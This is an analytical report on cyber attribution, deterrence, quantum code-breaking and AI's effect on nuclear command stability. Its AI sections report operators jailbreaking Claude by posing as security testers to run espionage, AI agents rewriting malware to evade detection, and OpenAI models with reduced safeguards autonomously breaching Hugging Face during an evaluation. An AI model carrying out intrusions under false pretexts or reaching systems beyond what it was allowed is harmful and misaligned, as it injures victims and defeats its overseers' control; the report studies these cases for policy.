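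For the same reason, detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues imagine that Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia used to be conclusive and is now more likely to mean Israel, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking more. Because some of its attacks look Israeli, the chance that evidence against Israel is right falls from 76 to 62 percent, and Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well.

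Looking for certainty can also backfire, even with only one possible attacker. In another of their examples, the United States sees suspicious activity from North Korean servers during three-quarters of North Korean attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there is no attack. North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, so suspicious activity signals a real attack half the time, which is just enough for the United States to retaliate in some cases. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. Finding the code proves guilt, but not finding it gives them a new reason to suspect a false alarm, and the chance that the attack is real drops from 50 to 40 percent. The United States then retaliates less often when it sees suspicious activity without the code, and North Korea's attack rate rises from a quarter to a third.

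This happens only because North Korea knows what the analysts can do. An improvement in their abilities could neither weaken nor strengthen deterrence until the other side learned of it.

### Promising retaliation in advance

Retaliation can't prevent an attack that has already happened, so a defender unsure who attacked has good reason to hold back. A defender that could commit to retaliating beforehand would also consider the attacks its commitment would deter. Baliga and colleagues find that such a commitment makes every attacker attack less often. The defender could commit by publishing a doctrine or by giving military commanders standing authority to respond.

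The best commitment increases retaliation after some signals but not all. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is weak or strong. With a commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. Weak evidence in this example is equally likely whether or not anyone has attacked, so retaliating after it deters nobody. The defender should also direct its threats at whoever is easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive attacker, because extra threats are wasted on a state that would attack anyway.

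Baliga criticises blanket promises to retaliate in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018). If the United States told its commanders to respond with overwhelming force to any sign of a Chinese attack, anyone who wanted a war between the two countries could try to provoke one by faking those signs.

In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence. Adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked may choose the milder weapon instead of the stronger one. Baliga and colleagues connect this to the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, which allowed for a nuclear response to devastating non-nuclear attacks, including cyber attacks. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the danger of normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons.

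How certain a defender must be also depends on whom it might strike by mistake. If striking an innocent nuclear power would do 100 times as much harm as punishing the guilty party would do good, the defender needs to be more than 99 percent sure it has identified the attacker. Evidence from computer networks will rarely be that good, so a nuclear threat against an unidentified hacker is hard to believe. Such a threat is more credible against an attack so large that very few states could have carried it out.

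### How investigators name an attacker

In practice, people have to assemble the signal that the model takes as given. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes three levels of this work. Technical investigators establish how the intruder got in, using log files, malicious code and the servers that the code contacted. Operational analysts combine those traces with other intelligence to work out what kind of organisation could have done it. Senior officials and analysts then judge who was responsible and why, and leaders decide whether the answer is good enough to act on.

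The answers become less certain at each level. Investigators may be able to prove from a log file which password the intruder stole, but not what a foreign government hoped to achieve. Information also moves between the levels in both directions. The technical team may learn where to look from a spy's report or a diplomatic quarrel before any alarm has gone off.

Politics affects attribution from the start, because governments spend more on investigating attacks that do more damage. This somewhat supports deterrence, since a state will try hardest to trace the attacks it most wants to prevent. Rid and Buchanan add that a single mistake by an intruder may be all an investigator needs. Egloff observes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that the work is tedious, but that states have become better at it and investigators have attributed much of the significant activity.

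Naming the hackers may still leave the government's role unclear. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes between findings about whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Proof of one doesn't establish the others. For Chinese operations, the public record may identify the group but not the official who authorised the operation. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how a government can make its role harder to establish by delegating an attack to hackers outside the state. The same problem arose in 1914, when the police caught Gavrilo Princip moments after he shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, but Austria-Hungary wanted to know whether he was acting for Serbia.

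According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a single well-supported attribution takes weeks of focused work, partly because attackers plant false clues and borrow one another's tools. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events may move faster than the investigation. Yet retaliation doesn't have to be quick to deter. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait a month for the evidence, and an attacker who knows this gains little from a month of anonymity. Delay is much more dangerous for a government that fears that an intrusion is the start of a disarming strike. Secure retaliatory forces therefore give investigators more time to identify the attacker.

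### What AI does for attackers

AI agents, programs that complete a series of tasks with little supervision, can now carry out much of an intrusion. How powerful these operations can become is a separate matter from whether anyone can trace them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators used its Claude Code software against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving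 the attack.

An operation like this leaves investigators less evidence inside the victim's network. Analysts have long used custom-built malware and human habits, such as working hours, language and favourite shortcuts, to identify attackers. These operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and no person was typing for most of the operation.

Anthropic nevertheless attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Unlike the victims, it could see how the operators used their accounts and what they asked Claude to do, and it mapped the operation over about ten days. But it published no evidence for the link to China, so outsiders can't judge how strong that link is. The case shows that a company can detect an AI-run operation on its own service, but proving to a sceptical government who ordered the operation is harder.

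Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, nearly all of which used Claude models less capable than the company's Fable and Mythos models. It concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because lone individuals now run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic found that high-risk users were now distinguished by how they coordinated AI agents, and no longer by their own technical skill. Investigators can therefore no longer rule out amateurs when they see a complex attack, which leaves them with more suspects.

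A longer list of possible attackers can make attribution less reliable, even if A and B behave as they did in the worked example. Suppose C, who previously lacked the skill to attack, now attacks with probability 0.1, and half of C's attacks look like B's. The probability that a signal pointing to B is correct then falls from 0.67 to 0.08 / 0.17, or 0.47, whether or not C knows that B exists.

The 2026 cases also include attackers who used stolen access keys, the credentials customers use to connect to an AI service. This makes the activity appear to come from the key's owner. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations that spring switched between stolen keys to blend in with their owners' normal traffic.

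Another group used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rewrite the code until they no longer did. This weakens a standard method of attribution, which is to match an attack's code with code from earlier attacks. Anthropic still linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, through its methods, its targets and a Russian-speaking operator's online alias. In a third case, the company traced an espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Even these details don't establish whether a government was directing them.

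### Whether AI can impersonate a state

AI might also help an attacker pass for somebody else. To test this, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 agents instructions based on the entries for five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. They then set the agents against AI defenders in two simulated networks. The defenders had a 30-minute head start, and each contest lasted about six hours.

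Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now operate like state hacking groups, and that this fundamentally undermines attribution based on methods. In all ten of their trials on a business network, the attacking agents took over between 2 and 12 machines, and between 55 and 80 percent of the methods each agent used appeared in the catalogue entry for the group it was imitating. In all ten trials on a military network, the defenders stopped the attackers or held them to a stalemate.

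The results don't support quite so strong a conclusion. Many hacking groups use the same common methods, so a 70 percent match with one group's entry might come with a 60 percent match with another's. The match also doesn't show whether an experienced analyst, who would also consider servers, targets and secret intelligence, would blame the wrong state. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the attacking agents. On the other hand, the agents used only public information and a model that newer ones have since surpassed. An intelligence service with private knowledge of a rival's methods could probably do better.

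In eight of the ten business trials, the attackers took control of the defenders' management software and used it to send commands. No group's profile included an instruction to do this. Such a habit might help an investigator identify which AI model carried out an attack, but not who was using it.

### What AI does for investigators

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI. They reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but did not know which model the agent ran on.

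OpenAI announced within days that its own models had breached Hugging Face during an evaluation for which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) attributes the delay to the evidence being split between the two companies. Hugging Face had the traces of the attack and OpenAI had the records of the test, and neither could identify the source until their investigations connected. The paper proposes a standard procedure for victims to ask an AI company to trace an agent to its operator.

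The Hugging Face case turned out well because both companies were American, they weren't adversaries, and OpenAI came forward. A Chinese ministry that suffered the same accident during a confrontation over Taiwan would have to take an American company's word that nobody had ordered the attack. The ministry might have an excellent record of what the agent did and still draw the wrong conclusion about why. A tracing procedure also wouldn't help identify an attacker who ran a downloaded model on private machines, because no outside company would hold the records.

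AI can reduce the weeks of work that attribution takes. *Rising From the Ashes* suggests that agents could gather evidence, propose suspects and point out weaknesses in the case, making it practical to investigate many more incidents. The published tests of this are old. In early 2025, *CyLens* reported that ChatGPT-4o named the right threat actor about 40 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a much smaller model built for the task. In a preliminary test for *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a language model read a report on one hacking group and listed 11 methods, seven of which were false positives. Current models are much stronger and may make fewer of these errors, but an invented clue would be a serious problem in a case against a nuclear power.

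Detecting more intrusions faster won't necessarily improve deterrence. If AI monitoring reveals thousands of intrusions that nobody can attribute, a government may, like Iran in the example, detect more attacks but punish attackers less often. AI that exposed false alarms would help it more. Tools that help investigators recognise when one attacker is imitating another would also help, but attackers can test their disguises against the same tools.

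### Soldiers without insignia

Deniable attacks also happen outside computer networks. In March 2014 soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea, a part of Ukraine where Russia had a large naval base. Russia at first denied involvement, but annexed the territory within weeks. The denial created some confusion in the first days, when a response might have mattered most, but Russia clearly benefited from the takeover, and few governments were fooled for long.

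Blagden (2020) argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that people exaggerate the problem of attribution. An attacker who wants to coerce a government has to let it know what to concede, and the demand reveals what the attacker cares about. The victim can then threaten those interests even if it never traces the computers used in the attack.

This reasoning works well for coercion and for seizing territory. It is less useful when the attacker makes no demand, as in espionage or the quiet sabotage of a weapon before a war. Context can also fail to settle who was responsible. Rid and Buchanan cite the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in the summer of 2014, when governments had to make important decisions while responsibility was still contested. The Crimea case also offers little evidence about nuclear deterrence, since Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

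### Catalytic war

An attacker may want the victim to blame another state, either to avoid punishment or, worse, to start a war between the two. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, returns to a Cold War fear that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Strategists called this scenario, which has never occurred, catalytic war, because a catalyst sets off a chemical reaction and comes through it unchanged.

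Johnson thinks it is becoming more plausible that a third party without nuclear weapons could interfere with early-warning satellites and radars. He accepts that this is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to bring it within reach of more of them. His opening example is from 2016, when Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fabricated report of an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry exposed the report as false. The episode went no further than a threat on Twitter, well short of preparations for war.

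A catalytic attack succeeds only if four things happen. The third party must do something serious enough to justify a military response. The victim must blame the intended state, and must retaliate before anyone corrects the mistake. The accused state, which knows it is innocent, must then escalate instead of explaining itself. If each step had an even chance, one attempt in 16 would succeed. If a severe crisis raised each chance to 80 percent, about two in five would succeed. Most of the danger is therefore in existing crises, when a smaller provocation would be enough.

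Political context is supposed to protect against this by narrowing the list of suspects, but it may narrow the list to the wrong one if the attacker is a provocateur. In the worked example, let A be the victim's main rival and B the third party. If A attacks at a rate of 0.2, a signal that points to A is right 89 percent of the time. If a crisis makes the victim expect attacks from A at a rate of 0.4, the figure rises to 94 percent. A victim that needed to be 90 percent sure before using force would therefore strike during the crisis on the same evidence that would have been too weak before it. The victim would usually be right about the attacker, but a single mistake would be enough for B's provocation to work.

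Doubt about who attacked makes such a mistake less likely. If the victim knew that B could make 60 percent of its attacks look like A's, it would be only 84 percent confident in a signal pointing to A during the crisis, and it would wait. A government that takes AI impersonation seriously is therefore harder to trick into a war, but it is also less able to deter A, because A can blame B for its own attacks.

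Past behaviour suggests that governments hesitate to retaliate when they are unsure who attacked them. American investigators traced the Titan Rain intrusions of the early 2000s, which took data from military networks, to addresses in China. The United States appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate, and Baliga and colleagues think the possibility of a false flag was a key reason. They also suggest that misattribution could stop a conflict from spreading, because a state that can't tell who struck it may not strike back. But the past cases were mostly espionage, in which waiting did the victim little harm.

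Tracking missile launches is a stronger protection. Satellites detect the heat of a rising missile, and radars follow its path. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that if North Korea attacked the United States with nuclear weapons, Americans would see who did it. A third party that fired its own missile would probably reveal itself, because the path leads back to the launch site. A submarine launch would be harder to attribute, because a launch site at sea does not show which state fired the missile, but very few states have submarines that can fire long-range missiles.

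Tracking therefore makes it very difficult to start a nuclear war by firing a missile and making it look like someone else's. It gives much less protection against a cyber attack or an act of sabotage that leads to conventional fighting, which might then escalate. Tracking also works only if the warning system is sound. If a third party could insert false launches into that system, the victim would see detailed tracks of nonexistent missiles, apparently rising from its rival's territory.

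## Whether code-breaking and intrusion can undermine nuclear command

A state would have reason to doubt its ability to retaliate if it feared that its warning system would show false tracks or that launch orders would never reach its submarines. An adversary could try to break the codes that protect messages, or get inside the computers that send and receive them. Quantum computers mainly threaten the codes, while AI mainly helps intruders. In 2026, however, AI also began to produce new results in code-breaking.

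### What a quantum computer would break

In a symmetric cipher, such as AES, the sender and receiver share one secret key, which somebody has to deliver to both of them first. In public-key cryptography, each party publishes one key and keeps a related one secret, so two strangers can agree on a shared key over an open line without that delivery. Digital signatures use similar mathematics. The owner of a secret key signs an order or a software update, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it is genuine.

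RSA, the best-known public-key system, is safe only as long as nobody can factor a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this quickly by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep only the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, so the next step uses 7 squared, which leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

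Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end and sometimes a second attempt. The hard part is finding the length of the repeating pattern in the powers, which for a 617-digit RSA number is far beyond any ordinary computer. A quantum computer can put its qubits into a mixture of all the powers and make the wrong answers cancel out, like overlapping waves. A version of this method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys.

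AES has no known pattern of this kind. The main quantum attack on it, Grover's algorithm, finds the key in roughly the square root of the usual number of tries. For a 128-bit key, it would still need about 2^64 evaluations of the cipher, one after another, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). At a microsecond each, these would take about 585,000 years. Sharing the work among a million quantum computers would make the search only about a thousand times faster, and a 256-bit key would need about 2^128 evaluations.

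Armed forces can deliver symmetric keys by courier, as they did before public-key cryptography existed, and Shor's algorithm doesn't help an attacker read or forge an order protected only by keys delivered this way. Governments don't disclose how much their nuclear networks depend on public-key cryptography. The systems around those networks probably depend on it more, since public-key signatures commonly protect software updates and remote access.

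### How large a machine it would take

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. This is why estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break encryption have been so high. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) traces how far they have fallen for RSA with 2,048-bit keys. An estimate first posted in 2019 put the requirement at 20 million physical qubits. In May 2025 one of its authors cut the figure to 1 million, and a later design needs fewer than 100,000.

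The newest estimates vary with the hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) assumes superconducting qubits, which are fast. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) assumes single atoms held by lasers, which are slower but, in its design, need less error correction. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) assumes a superconducting design that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

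| Target | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Babbush and colleagues |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Cat | Up to 30,000 | 1 hour | Londe |
| RSA-2048 | Cat | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Londe |
| RSA-2048 | Cat | About 611,000 | 1.25 hours | Londe |
| RSA-2048 | Atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days | *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* |

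These figures depend on hardware that nobody has built at the necessary scale. Londe's estimate of 23,000 qubits assumes that a qubit flips between 0 and 1 by mistake only about once a century. If it flips once an hour, the machine needs about 45,000. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that the 2025 estimate of about a million qubits assumes a chip with no defective qubits.

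Present machines are much smaller. Researchers have demonstrated fault-tolerant processing on up to 500 atomic qubits. They have also trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array, but holding atoms in place is much easier than computing with them. Krelina put the largest superconducting systems at hundreds of reliable qubits in mid-2025. On the most favourable estimate, breaking an elliptic-curve key would take 10,000 atoms, about 20 times as many as in the demonstrated processor. The gap is larger for superconducting machines.

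The fall from 20 million qubits to 23,000 came almost entirely from theoretical work, so a government can't judge the danger just by watching the hardware grow. Governments may also have less published research to use in future. Babbush and colleagues kept their quantum circuits secret and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. They think researchers should now stop publishing the details of better attacks. This keeps the details from criminals, but it also makes it harder for rival governments to tell how close each other's code-breakers are to succeeding.

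Official deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, are still years away. In 2025, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to move their most important systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035. An American presidential memorandum of 2022 also aimed for 2035. Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026) quotes a more urgent statement of 2 December 2026, in which nine technology companies urged organisations to move "as soon as possible", without naming a date.

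### Old messages and live orders

An adversary can record a state's encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, and new encryption can't protect messages that have already been recorded. How much the state loses depends on how long the contents stay sensitive. A launch order is out of date within hours, but a report on the noise a submarine makes could be useful to an enemy for the submarine's whole life. If a navy sent such a report in 2034 under the old encryption, and the submarine served for another 30 years, a quantum computer built at any time before 2064 could expose the report while it was still useful.

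Forging a live order is much harder because the forger has to break a signature key while it is still in use. Replacing the old signatures before a quantum computer exists therefore removes the threat. Babbush and colleagues distinguish fast machines, which could break a key in the minutes before a payment goes through, from slow ones, which could attack only keys that had been exposed for a long time. Their subject is cryptocurrency, but the distinction also applies to military messages, since a machine that needed 97 days to break a key would be useless against one that changed every day.

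A forged launch order would also need more than a valid signature to be convincing. American launch crews check an order against codes on sealed cards that they keep in a safe, and factoring cannot reveal those codes. An adversary might do better to forge a software update. Manufacturers often use one signing key for years, so even a slow quantum computer could break the key while it is still in use, and the forged update could then carry hostile code into a radar or a communications terminal. The cryptography that protects a nuclear force's supporting systems may therefore be more exposed than the cryptography that protects the launch order.

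### Whether a breach could go unnoticed

Al-Rodhan warned that a state with a quantum computer might enter a rival's military networks unnoticed. Going unnoticed is most plausible for eavesdropping, because recording a radio signal and decrypting it elsewhere leaves no trace on the victim's systems. Britain read much of Germany's Enigma traffic during the Second World War, and German commanders kept trusting the machine. The British sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they already knew about, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it when the attack followed. A state that acts on decrypted messages risks revealing that it has broken the code, though an attacker planning a disarming strike might need to use the intelligence only once.

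Changing something inside a network is harder to hide. A forged signature gets hostile code past one check, but the code then has to run, alter data and perhaps send messages, all of which defenders can look for. They may still miss the code, as Iran did for some time with Stuxnet. Even if they find it, they may not be able to tell who put it there.

A secret breach would affect a crisis differently from a suspected one. If the victim doesn't know about the breach, it has no new reason to be afraid, but the attacker expects to lose less by striking first. In Ellsberg's comparison, this lowers the attacker's threshold for striking first, and the victim can't take the change into account. If the victim wrongly suspects a breach, it may lose confidence in a network that works.

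Suspicions that a code has been broken spread easily. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours about a major discovery in November 2026, including false claims on social media that RSA had been broken. The rumours subsided after Anthropic published the real results, which did not concern RSA. An intelligence agency that had broken a rival's codes would publish nothing, so a rumour about it could last for years.

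### Keys carried by light

Quantum key distribution could reveal some eavesdropping as it happens. In the best-known version, the sender encodes each bit of the key in a particle of light, using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver also picks settings at random, and the two sides keep only the bits for which their settings matched. An eavesdropper who measures every particle has to guess the setting, which on average corrupts a quarter of the bits kept. If the two sides compare 50 of those bits, their chance of finding no errors is 0.75 to the fiftieth power, or less than one in a million.

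That is an advantage over ordinary encryption, but it solves only a small part of the problem. The two parties must first verify each other's identity with a shared secret or a digital signature. Optical fibre absorbs light, so long routes usually need relay stations, and an intruder inside a relay can read the key. Submerged submarines can't receive keys this way, so they would have to load them in port, where a courier could already deliver them. An adversary who can't read the key can still block it by cutting the fibre or blinding the receiver.

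For a nuclear force, getting the order through usually matters more than keeping it secret. The US National Security Agency has declined to recommend quantum key distribution for national security systems, partly because it is easy to disrupt. Krelina sees a modest role for it, as a supplement to post-quantum encryption where users need a high level of assurance.

Each side should want its rival to have secure links, like the partner's padlock in Schelling's example, because a government that is more confident its orders will get through has less reason to fire early. Secure links could still unsettle a government that monitors its rival's traffic for signs of attack. It would lose some reassurance if the traffic became unreadable, and it might take the change as a sign of preparation. But symmetric ciphers with long keys already keep most such listeners out, and satellites would still show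 whether bombers were idle.

The worry is more serious while states are switching from old encryption to new. If only one state has protected its links, the other may fear that its rival can read its messages while it can no longer read the rival's. Post-quantum encryption could cause the same imbalance, so the danger comes more from unequal progress than from quantum key distribution itself.

### What AI has done to codes

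Three results from 2026 show AI contributing to cryptanalysis, or code-breaking. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate American standard for post-quantum signatures and had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

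In September Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to help factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. AI agents adapted existing software to run on idle graphics processors, so the work needed no quantum computer. Factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, by the standard formula for the best non-quantum method, which a large organisation could manage. A 2,048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much work as RSA-896.

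The third result concerns the post-quantum standards meant to replace RSA. Two of the main American ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that attacks the particular structure of these lattices. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the American government two weeks before publication.

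The attack is useless in practice at present. Even at the lowest security levels of the two standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 operations, and known attacks that need vastly fewer are already impractical. But according to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers, enlarging the keys would add much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It wants the move to post-quantum cryptography to continue, because a quantum computer could break the old systems far more easily.

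CIRG also recommends combining cryptographic methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace a method quickly. Quick replacement is difficult for a nuclear force, whose submarines and satellites stay in service for decades. If every link uses the same kind of lattice-based cryptography, one mathematical discovery could weaken them all, just as one good sensor could expose a whole class of submarines.

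### From a company network to a nuclear one

AI has advanced faster at breaking into networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. By December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Both took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

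The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A hostile state could arrange to use models without safeguards, but it could not count on an undefended network or extra initial access.

The differences between a nuclear command network and a company network matter more than the quality of the attacker's code. The most sensitive parts of a nuclear command network have no connection to the internet, so the attacker needs a person, a supplier or a piece of equipment to carry the code inside. The attacker may then find old or specially built machines that it has never been able to practise on. It also has to make the attack work at a chosen hour, possibly years later, without having tested it on the real network. The AISI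 test and the three cryptanalysis results provide no evidence about any of these steps.

Isolating a network from the internet doesn't guarantee that it is safe from intrusion. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably on a portable drive. Nuclear networks also need maintenance and replacement parts, and their warning systems take in data from distant satellites and radars. These networks are becoming more digital too. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put the cost of replacing old analogue equipment in American nuclear command with modern computing and communications at more than $77 billion.

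### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

Nobody can observe a cyber attack on nuclear command in a real nuclear crisis, so Schneider and colleagues used a wargame to study how people would respond to the possibility. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 players in 115 teams took part, at universities, military colleges and a weapons laboratory in several countries, and finally online. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

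In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Most teams played both scenarios. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario it played, choosing from 16 types of action, and the players then explained their reasoning in a survey.

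Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had an exploit, a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Another had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third had both, and the fourth had neither. The briefings described the two cyber weapons in almost the same words. Each had a high probability of success, but nobody knew how long its effect would last.

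| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and the differences in nuclear alerts there are small enough to be chance. The result for nuclear attacks in the second scenario is less likely to be chance. The percentages correspond to about eight of the 97 teams, all of them among the 50 that had an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, that would happen only about once in 270 repetitions of the experiment. The gap between 21 and 11 percent amounts to only about two teams and could easily be chance.

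### Why fear restrained the players and confidence did not

No team's plan cited fear of losing the ability to launch as a reason for using nuclear weapons, although many strategists had expected that fear to make a vulnerable state fire early. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent said in the first scenario that it made them more restrained about nuclear use, and 48 percent said so in the second. Some explained that they didn't trust their own weapons to launch.

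This makes sense in Ellsberg's comparison, where losses of 60 from striking first and 100 from being struck gave a threshold of 0.6. A state that learns its launch orders may not get through also learns that its first strike may fail, leaving the enemy with more weapons to fire back. The loss from striking first might then rise to 80 and the loss from being struck to 110, which lifts the threshold to about 0.73. A cyber attack of this kind also blocks missiles without destroying them, so a state that waits may recover the use of its weapons.

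An exploit instead lowers the threshold, as better sensors would, because fewer of the enemy's weapons could hit back. Its effect is temporary, so the attacker has to destroy the weapons by other means before they work again. The attacker also can't easily use the exploit as a threat, because a warning would reveal what the enemy needs to repair. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario described counterforce attacks, 19 combined the exploit with attacks such as air strikes, 20 relied on the exploit alone, and only four didn't use it.

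Players also seem to have trusted the exploit too much. Many described it as covert or as less escalatory than bombing, though a government that suddenly loses contact with its missiles might conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Some teams with a vulnerability planned to patch it, even though their briefing said they didn't know how. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway. The form may have encouraged this, since a cyber attack on nuclear command was one of the 16 actions they could tick.

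Vulnerable command networks also created a slower danger, because several teams responded by letting lower commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command network, even if no nuclear attack had taken place, so a cyber attack meant to prevent nuclear war could trigger it.

### What the game can show

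Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fairly strong evidence that having an exploit changed what players planned, but it doesn't show how often real leaders would act this way. Players spent about three hours on an invented crisis, and no real lives depended on their decisions. Seventy-one percent were American, and only 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts. Each team made one plan per scenario and no opponent responded, so the game could not show what a frightened government would do after its screens went blank.

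Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber weapon stronger than they thought likely, to test whether it would matter even at its most effective. They say a real one could do so much only against a highly centralised network with few backups. If an order can travel by satellite, by aircraft and by very low frequency radio, an intruder has to stop all of them at once. An attacker would have to believe it could do this, but the players believed in their exploit after reading a few lines in a briefing. A real government would have more evidence, but some of it might be results like AISI's, which show that AI can take over a company network and could persuade officials that a nuclear one would be only a little harder.

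## How people judge warnings, advice and threats that come from machines

Officials who overrate a cyber weapon because an AI model did well in a test are still using their own judgement, though badly. Al-Rodhan made the stronger claim that AI will remove the human decision-maker from the crisis. Whether it does depends on whether the machine warns or advises a person who then decides, prepares a decision so quickly that the person approving it has little time to examine it, or acts without human approval.

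Conventional forces already use machines in all three ways. Most military decision-support systems are still in development, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) names several that armies have used. Israel used systems called Gospel and Lavender to suggest targets in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta combines battlefield sensor data to produce recommendations. The United States uses its Maven Smart System largely to save time. Some air defences, including the Patriot, can fire automatically at what they classify as an incoming missile.

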